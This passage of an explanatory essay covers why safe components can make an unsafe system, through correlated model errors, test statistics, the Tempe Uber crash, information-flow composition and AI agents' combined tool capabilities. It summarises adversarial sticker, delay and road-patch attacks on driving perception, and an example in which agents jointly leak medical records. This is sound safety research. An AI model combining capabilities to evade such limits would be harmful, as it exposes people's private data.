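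Knight and Leveson concluded only that an N-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, but may still be worth building. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

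*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The researchers tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

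Ron and colleagues found that voting still reduced failures. They examined all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, which averaged 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. Part of this gain is less impressive because it came from two good programs outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, since two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one.

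### Shared errors in learned models

These experiments tested conventional programs, including some written by AI. Learned models may well share at least as many errors, because developers often train them by similar methods on overlapping data. The best measurements of shared errors come from language models, which are easy to compare on the same questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore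 not make better backups for each other.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would probably choose them too. But a vote still fails when enough models choose the same wrong option, whatever makes it tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

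In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the 1,000 pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. From an average correlation of 0.39 between judges, Kohli calculates that the nine are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and that adding more similar judges would never raise this above about 2.6. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most.

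A complete table of pairwise correlations does not determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three models face four equally likely situations. In one design, three of the situations each disable a different pair of models, and the fourth disables none. In another, three of the situations each disable a different single model, and the fourth disables all three. In both designs, each model fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as if the failures were independent. But all three models fail together a quarter of the time in the second design and never in the first.

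Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general result and reports a gap of this kind in tests of language models. All 67 models, from 21 providers, answered the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) incorrectly. That is about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because 17 is a small number of cases and an error in the answer key or automatic grading would make every model look wrong.

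Choosing models for diversity brings modest gains. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on a benchmark where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more per 100 unanswered. On a set of school mathematics problems, the reduction was 0.2 per 100. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing two models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the models' judgments in another way, that share rose slightly.

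A radar and a camera have much less in common than two language models, so these numbers do not apply to a car. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults in hardware with separate housings and power supplies. The assumption is less reasonable for design faults. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. If a car passes its radar and camera data through networks trained on the same recordings, it may lose some of the independence that the different sensors provided.

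### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Engineers could avoid these questions by testing the whole system until they had seen enough successes. A system with failure rate r passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below r, engineers need enough trials that a system with rate r would pass them all less than 5% of the time. That takes about 3/r trials, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one trial fails, the required number rises to about 4.7/r.

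The 200 acceptance tests in the 1986 experiment could therefore rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. One of the programs that passed them later failed 9,656 times in a million, or about 1%. A program with that failure rate had roughly a one in seven chance of passing.

The distance network's developers tested 100,000 images and found no overestimate above 3 m. By the rule of three, the rate of such overestimates is below 3 in 100,000 images. At 36,000 images an hour, that limit allows about one such overestimate an hour. The calculation assumes the images are independent samples. If they came from a continuous recording at ten images a second, they would cover less than three hours of driving and might contain only a few dozen different obstacles.

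To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A million cars driven for an hour a day could accumulate those hours in a little over eight years, but people would already be riding in them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

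Independence would make the task far easier. Two independent channels fail together once in a billion trials if each fails about 3 times in 100,000. Engineers could establish that rate for each channel with about 95,000 failure-free trials, instead of running three billion trials of the pair. But they would first have to show that the channels are independent, and Butler and Finelli explain why testing cannot do this. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably contain no joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the programs were independent, although the system was about a thousand times worse than they believed. Tests can expose a strong correlation, as they did in 1986, but they cannot rule out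 a weaker one that would still matter.

### Why an average says little about rare conditions

A test set usually gives an average over all conditions. Bensalem and colleagues write a network's expected error as a sum over all possible inputs, weighting each input the network gets wrong by how often it occurs. Rare inputs therefore add almost nothing to the total, however badly the network handles them.

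Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 test images show an obstacle against a low sun. If the network is wrong on all of them and right on the rest, its accuracy is 99.9%, but a driver heading west on a clear evening may spend ten minutes in the condition where it always fails. Even if the network is right on all 100, the rule of three excludes only error rates above 3% in low sun. To bound the error rate for each combination of light, weather and road type, engineers have to collect enough images of every combination.

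The average also depends on where the car drives. If low sun accounts for 5% of images in another country, the same network will be 95% accurate there. This is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers tested a component on and those it receives in use. The National Academies committee similarly criticizes machine learning components for resting on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events". It wants developers to verify accuracy throughout the operational domain.

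Several parts also tend to fail together in rare conditions. For example, low sun may blind the camera and also hide the brake lights of the car ahead from a human driver who is meant to take over. Bensalem and colleagues therefore accept an average error rate for a perception network only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Where they expect a correlation, they recommend a guarantee for the specific input the system is processing.

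### Acting only when the network is reliable

A guarantee for each input would answer much of this argument. The car can use a network that is sometimes wrong if it can tell when to trust it. The National Academies committee proposes that a network output its uncertainty for each input, so that the system relies on it only when the uncertainty is low. Suppose a network is wrong on 3% of images, but almost all its errors fall among the 10% on which it is least certain. If the errors outside that 10% amount to 0.1% of all images, the car can use the other 90% with an error rate of about 0.11%.

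This works only if the reported uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that the network is wrong on about 1% of the images for which it reports a 1% chance of error. Developers can check this on test images, but the rule of three applies again. To show that the network is wrong on fewer than one in a million accepted images, they need about three million accepted images without an error. Calibration is also an average, so a network that reports too little uncertainty in low sun and too much at noon can still appear well calibrated.

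The system also needs something safe to do when it rejects an image. Rejecting more images reduces errors but makes the system less useful. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a monitor that rejects everything makes any network safe. They propose a monitor that groups the network's past decisions by the internal features the network computed, and accepts a new decision only if it resembles earlier correct ones. Within each group, the number of past examples gives a statistical bound on the error. This bound applies to new images only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Bensalem and colleagues left combining the groups into one overall guarantee for future work.

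Measures of uncertainty often become less reliable when the inputs change. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two language models had both accepted. On familiar kinds of data, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On datasets it had not seen, this fell to 64–66%.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) applies the approach to a whole system, an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and whether it is pointing the right way, and a conventional controller steers. Asaadi and colleagues built a probabilistic model that links the aircraft's true position at each moment to its previous position, the network's earlier estimates and the current image. The model gives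 the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline, both at the current moment and a short time ahead. This system-level probability accounts for how an error at one moment affects the next, which the union bound cannot do.

Asaadi and colleagues fitted the model to data from a flight simulator, with the same mix of weather and times of day used to train and test the network. Because earlier work had shown that unusual images could mislead the network, they also included a detector for unfamiliar images. When the detector raises an alarm, the model stops treating the image as good evidence of the aircraft's position. The calculated probability is therefore only as trustworthy as the detector. According to the National Academies committee, such detectors rely on assumptions that cannot be checked before deployment, because they require the training data to vary in every important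 way that new inputs might. If all the training images show dry runways, the network may never have learned the features that distinguish a wet one, and the detector may then raise no alarm for a wet runway.

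## How components alter each other's inputs

The failure rates used so far came from fixed sets of test inputs. In a working system, a component gets its inputs from the system. The car's earlier movements determine what its camera records, and other components produce the numbers that its controller uses. An error rate that was correct in the test can therefore be wrong in the car, even if the component, the roads and the weather are the same.

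### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe the closed loop of a camera-guided vehicle in four equations:

oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)

ŝₜ = h(oₜ)

uₜ = π(ŝₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

At step t, the sensor g turns the vehicle's true state sₜ and its surroundings eₜ into an image oₜ. The network h estimates the state from the image, the controller π chooses an action uₜ from the estimate, and the laws of motion f determine the next state. An error in the estimate changes the action, which changes the next state and therefore the next image.

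Suppose engineers train a network to steer using recordings of a good human driver. Nearly all the recordings show the road from the middle of the lane. If the network steers slightly wrongly, the car drifts towards the edge, where the view is rare in the recordings. The network is more likely to make another mistake there, which takes the car further out. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives the same explanation of why small errors accumulate. A test on recordings cannot reveal the problem, because the human driver's steering determines the next image regardless of the network's output.

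*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than an expert a network can perform when its mistakes change its later inputs. Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's actions. Suppose that a run has T steps, that each step incurs a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and that in the situations the expert encounters, the network differs from the expert with an average probability of ε per step. By the union bound, the probability that the network departs from the expert's actions at some point in a run is at most Tε. Until then, the network encounters only situations the expert would have reached, so the measured error rate applies. Afterwards it may not apply, and in the worst case every remaining step incurs a penalty of 1, up to T in total. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

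With ε = 0.00001 and T = 1,000 (100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), at most 1% of runs contain a departure. If the car recovers immediately each time, the expected number of bad steps per run is Tε, or 0.01. If it never recovers, that number can reach T²ε, or 10, a thousand times higher. The average of 10 is slightly misleading, since 99 runs in 100 would have no bad steps and the remaining one could go wrong from beginning to end.

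The result is a worst-case upper limit, which assumes that ε describes the expert's situations and that a single departure can ruin the rest of the run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the quadratic growth as an inability to get back on track. Many systems can recover. A car that has drifted left can steer right, and if it always recovers within five steps, the expected cost in the example is at most about 0.05. But to rely on this, engineers need to know how well the network steers when the car is off-centre, which the recordings leave out.

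The error can also grow faster than quadratically. A steering angle is continuous, so a network will almost never match the expert's angle exactly, and small deviations can compound. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, 1 mm becomes almost 14 m after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some tasks the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the underlying learning problem is ordinary.

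A language model working through a long task alters its own input, because it reads its earlier output before producing more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context, the text they are working from, contains their own past errors. Asking a model to check its work did not fully remove the effect. Showing it only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this is possible only when the task does not depend on earlier turns. An error rate measured on single questions, or on steps with a correct history, will therefore underestimate the error rate on a long task.

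### Training on the situations the system creates

The standard remedy is to train the network on the situations it gets itself into. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes while gradually replacing the expert's actions with the network's. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed the idea into a method called DAgger. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) sets out the procedure:

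1. The expert and the current network share control, with the expert in charge for a fraction β of the time.
2. The expert labels every situation that arises with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and retrain the network on the whole collection.
4. They repeat the process with the new network.

The recordings now include a car near the edge of its lane and the steering that brings it back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. The procedure is harder to use on a real road, because someone has to let an unfinished network drive, and get into trouble, to find out which situations it handles badly.

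Even unlimited advice from an expert does not help if recovery is impossible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions about the task, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training. The braking car shows why, since even the best driver cannot stop it before the obstacle once it is 20 m away at 20 m/s.

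DAgger also changes what an error rate describes. An error rate measured on the situations the network creates is valid in the loop, but it depends on the controller, the brakes and the tyres as well as on the network. If another team adjusts the controller, the car will encounter different situations, and the old figure may no longer hold. The engineers have in effect measured a property of the whole system, which they had hoped to derive from its parts.

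### Models that adapt to each other's mistakes

Components can also come to depend on each other during training. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call this entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. In their example of a model with inputs x₁ to xₙ, if the distribution of x₁ changes, retraining may change how the model uses all the other inputs. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. They call this the CACE principle ("Changing Anything Changes Everything").

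Suppose the distance network always reads 4 m too low. If the braking controller is also a learned component, it can learn from examples to brake when the reading is 26 m, because the obstacle is then actually 30 m away. The two errors cancel and the car stops safely. Then the perception team removes the 4 m error. The new network passes every test that the old one passed and does better on most of them. But the controller still brakes at a reading of 26 m, which is now the true distance. The car needs up to 27 m to stop, so it can hit the obstacle at 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h.

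Conventional programs sometimes depend on each other's bugs too. A programmer might add 4 m to a reading to correct a known error in the sensor software. A colleague can find and delete that line of code, but a neural network may spread a similar correction across thousands of weights without anyone knowing it exists.

In this example, retraining the controller on the new readings would solve the problem, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining is not always enough. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves one model on its own test but worsens a second model that uses its output, even after engineers retrain the second model. They assume that teams train the models separately, which is often necessary when a cloud provider supplies one of them or when hundreds of other models use the same output.

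Wu and colleagues divide the second model's error into three parts, any of which can grow when the first model improves:

- **Upstream error.** The first model's output may lose information that the second one needs. For example, an image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may do so by treating all dogs alike, which makes its output less useful to a model that identifies breeds.
- **Approximation error.** The information may still be there, but in a form that the second model cannot use. If the second model can only separate two classes with a straight line, more accurate inputs are worse for it when they require a curve.
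- **Estimation error.** The second model may be able to represent the right answer but have too few training examples to find it.

If two models make opposite mistakes, a third model that combines their outputs may have learned to cancel them, and correcting one of the two then exposes the other's mistakes. Improving one model can also make the two outputs more alike, so that the combination loses information that only one of them used to provide. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* likewise warns that improving one member of an ensemble may make the whole ensemble less accurate.

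### A better depth model and worse detectors

Wu and colleagues tested this on a system that might be part of a self-driving car. The first network compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, or how far it shifts from one image to the other. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so disparity gives distance. A fixed program converts these disparities into a three-dimensional point cloud, in which other networks detect cars and pedestrians.

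The researchers trained two versions of the first network, one to minimize errors in depth and the other to minimize errors in disparity. They judged both by their disparity error on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, and the second version was better, with an average error of 1.21 instead of 1.28. They then retrained two kinds of detector on the output of each version. The scores below are average precision, a measure of detection accuracy on which higher is better:

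| Detector | With the original network | With the improved network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

Car detection became slightly worse because the network improved only on nearby objects, and most of the cars were far away. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 m but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Disparity is inversely proportional to distance, so training a network to minimize disparity errors favors accuracy on nearby objects.

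The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 m, where the new network was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that the detectors did worse because they had also been trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the new network raised the scores from 30.53 to 34.20 and from 44.10 to 46.14. So the new depth estimates did help the detectors find nearby pedestrians, but only with a different training set.

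Disparity error seems to have been the wrong test, with the original network better where it mattered for cars. But the perception team could not have known this from their own component. Which errors matter depends on what the other models do with the output, and here they were different for the car and pedestrian detectors.

Changes that are harmless alone can also interact, so checking each one separately does not verify the combination. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects fake medical images and repeatedly proposes changes to itself. In one configuration, the tenth round added seven changes together, each safe on its own. Afterwards the balance of the detector's errors had reversed, so that it recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds did not correct this. This is a single case from a study of 49 such sequences.

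### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Even terrible test results for a component don't prove that the system is unsafe, because other components may compensate for its errors. Some of the best evidence comes from attacks on stop signs, in which researchers design stickers that make an object detector miss the sign.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs altered to fool detectors and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m away. They measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and randomly deleted detections to match the measured rates. The most effective attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time on average. But at 25 to 35 mph, none of the five attacks made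 the car cross the stop line in conditions where it stopped for an unaltered sign.

The main reason is timing. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still detected the sign in 90.4% of images. The car's tracker keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it several times in a row, so occasional misses made no difference.

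The attack also had less effect than the 71.2% figure suggests. That figure is a plain average over the nine distance ranges, and beyond 20 m the same detector never found the clean sign either. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the clean sign was 66.4%. Between 10 and 15 m, it found the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

These results are limited evidence of safety. Each combination of attack and speed was run only ten times, and ten runs without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 26%. The simulation also deleted detections independently, whereas real misses tend to cluster, and clustered misses cause a tracker to drop an object. With gentler braking, one of the original attacks caused violations at 35 mph, in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another.

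An attacker can also take the rest of the system into account. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where the car has to decide, and the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. At 25 mph, one redesigned attack had a component-level success rate of 70.4% and caused violations in 40% of runs, while an original attack with a 71.2% success rate had caused none. The two attacks targeted different detectors, but the comparison shows that the average success rate is a poor guide to the car's behavior. Attacks on a different target were dangerous even without redesign. An earlier T-shirt design that hides its wearer from detectors led to simulated collisions in about 47% of runs.

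Later tests on real cars support the main finding, with an important exception. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications. But some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular cars, so a low average does not mean that every car is safe.

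They traced much of the difference to memory. Once one of these cars recognizes a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognize it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works with probability 0.9 at each, independently, it succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of approaches. But the same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist, because one success is enough. A fake sign that fools the detector with probability 0.1 at each of ten independent moments would succeed in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of approaches.

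Other attacks do affect the whole system. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports that an attack that delays a car's perception caused collisions or stop-sign violations in an average of 97% of simulated cases, whereas two earlier attacks had no system-level effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer a car out of its lane before a driver could react, and calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found a lack of research on what separates attacks that affect the whole system from those that do not.

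### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car by installing its own driving system in a Volvo XC90. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car approached at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system recorded:

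| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
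| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian from more than 100 m away, and the system tracked her until the collision, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the object as new, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Even a steady "pedestrian" label would not have given her the goal of crossing there, because the designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But with a steady label, the software could have predicted the crossing from her movement.

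The delay left the car too little distance to stop. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed roughly 42 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it had to start braking a little over 2 s before impact. At that time, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

The system recognized an emergency 1.2 s before impact, with about 22 m left, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The pause also gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. When the pause ended, 0.2 s before impact, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision. The designers had not programmed the system to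 brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system active, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting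 it.

No technical part clearly failed its own specification. The automated system reported no sensor or system faults, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The path prediction, the one-second pause, the braking limits and the disabled Volvo system all worked as their designers intended. The labels were wrong, but the NTSB cites no requirement that they violated and describes correct identification as challenging for any such system. In terms of contracts, the path predictor worked well only if labels stayed the same, and the perception software did not guarantee that they would.

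Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road and forbade her to use a phone, but she was streaming a television show and looked down for most of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one.

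The system that the operator was supposed to supervise contributed to her inattention. According to the NTSB, people are very poor at monitoring automation, and they are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The emergency design assumed an attentive operator, but uneventful driving makes operators less attentive. Improving the automated system could therefore have made its human backup worse, much as a better depth network made the detectors worse.

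After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so that the factory brake could stay on. It also put a second person back in the car. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the system braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. But that version also identified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, so the simulation does not show whether the repaired connections between components would have been enough to avoid the collision if the labels had kept changing.

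## Safe parts that make an unsafe whole

In the Tempe crash, the software got the labels wrong, but a system can also fail when every part does exactly what its designers intended. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety engineers have long studied such accidents. These engineers treat safety as an emergent property, meaning one that depends on how the parts interact. By that standard, a model of any size is a component, so its benchmark score can't show that the whole system is safe.

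Some properties carry over from the parts to the whole. If no component contains a radio transmitter, the system doesn't contain one either. Other properties don't carry over. For example, a kettle and a heater that each draw 10 amps are each safe alone on a 16-amp circuit, but together they trip the breaker because the limit applies to their total current. An electrician can predict this by adding the two currents, but it is harder to know what to add up when the parts keep information secret, use tools or make decisions.

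### Two offices that keep a secret separately

Computer security researchers met this problem decades before anyone connected AI agents. A basic requirement for a system that handles secrets is noninterference: its private inputs must not affect what the public can see. McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) examined whether secure systems stay secure when connected. As *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) recounts, McCullough showed that noninterference and two other standard definitions of security do not guarantee that they will.

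A small example shows how a leak can arise. A client sends office A one private message if a merger is going ahead and none if it is not. To hide this, A tosses a coin to decide whether to send one or two dummy messages to a private recipient. Every evening it announces whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even. The coin makes both announcements equally likely with or without a merger, so the public learns nothing about the merger. Office B follows the same procedure with its own coin.

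Now suppose that each office sends its dummy messages to the other. Let s be 1 if the merger is going ahead and 0 if it is not, and let a and b be the numbers of dummies that A and B send. Then:

A's total = s + a + b

B's total = a + b

Each announcement on its own is still random. But one office announces "odd" and the other "even" exactly when s is 1, so anyone who reads both learns about the merger, even though both offices followed their procedures.

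The leak requires messages to travel in both directions. If B sends its dummies to a third party instead, the totals are s + a and a + b. An observer who compares them learns only whether s + b is odd, and B's coin hides s. This fits Zakinthinos and Lee's (1995) proof that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback between the components.

### Why the assume-guarantee rule does not cover secrecy

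Nobody can tell from a single evening whether office A keeps its secret. If the merger is going ahead and A announces "odd", the announcement is harmless only because A could also have announced "odd" without a merger. Secrecy is therefore a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of possible traces. The assume-guarantee rule deals with trace properties, which accept or reject each trace separately.

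*Hypercontracts* (2021) uses one-bit values to explain why no trace property can express noninterference. In one version of the argument, two programs ignore their secret input. One always outputs 0 and the other always outputs 1, so both are secure. A trace property that accepts both programs must accept the traces "secret 0, output 0" and "secret 1, output 1". But a program that publishes the secret has only those two traces, so the property would accept it too.

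For systems that make random choices, *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) describes a requirement called generalized noninterference. For any two possible traces, there must be a third that combines the public events of one with the secret events of the other. In the example, the secret event is the client's message.

This requirement can fail when two components are connected, because each can then do only what fits with the other's behaviour, which removes some traces. Removing traces never breaks a trace property, since the remaining traces still satisfy it, and the assume-guarantee rule relies on this. But secrecy can depend on a trace that was removed. While the offices worked separately, both could announce "odd" on the same evening whether or not there was a merger. Once they exchange dummies, both can announce "odd" only if there is no merger.

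Researchers have found ways around this, usually by requiring more of each part. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a stricter property called restrictiveness, which connected systems have if each part has it. *Hypercontracts* extends contracts to hyperproperties, so that engineers can use the parts' contracts to derive how information flows through the whole system. The problem still affects ordinary software, even without learned components. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that two programs can each meet the security condition that practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce, but be insecure when they run side by side.

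### Harmless capabilities that combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, makes a similar argument about AI agents that use tools. In Spera's model, a capability is something a system can do, such as search a database. A rule S → T means that a system with all the capabilities in S can also obtain those in T. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is every capability that a system starting with A can eventually have. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and, for every rule S → T, contains T whenever it contains S.

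To compute the closure, one starts with A, applies every rule whose conditions are met, and repeats until nothing new appears. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The proof that safety does not compose needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden, and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}. For example, u₁ might be reading customers' medical records, u₂ sending email outside the company, and f leaking the records. Then:

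cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent that can only read records is safe, and so is an agent that can only send email. A team with one of each can leak the records, because leaking requires both capabilities. If gaining a new capability never required more than one existing capability, a team could do only what at least one of its members could do alone. Checking every pair of agents would not be enough, because a leak might require three capabilities that three different agents hold.

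Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how common such joint dependencies are. They appeared in 42.6% of the sequences (47.4% of those from ToolBench and 36.5% of those from TaskBench). An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the sample.

The 42.6% figure counts sequences in which several capabilities together enabled another one, whether or not the result was harmful. In Spera's trip-booking example, a system needs the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price. Most joint dependencies are probably just as harmless. The figure still shows that a safety analysis treating each capability separately would misrepresent many ordinary tasks.

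### What Spera's theorem rules out

Spera concedes that the phenomenon is not new. Logicians knew it from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain further ones. Gong and Qian, in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, had already analysed what happens when secure systems are joined. They found that most of the resulting problems are NP-complete, but that designers can sometimes build a secure global arrangement step by step from secure local ones.

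Spera goes too far in concluding that any architecture that relies only on component-level guarantees is incomplete, however carefully engineers design the components. The theorem shows only that it is not enough to check whether each agent can reach f by itself. Suppose the company instead forbids all its agents to send outside email. Inspectors can check this one agent at a time, and no team of approved agents can then leak the records by the route in the example. However, the rule also blocks outside email sent for good reasons. McCullough's restrictiveness similarly guarantees a property of the whole by placing stricter requirements on each part.

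The theorem also does not rule out checking the combination directly. Engineers can pool all the agents' capabilities and compute the closure of the pooled set. Spera's algorithm does this in time proportional to the size of the list of rules, so it remains practical for large systems.

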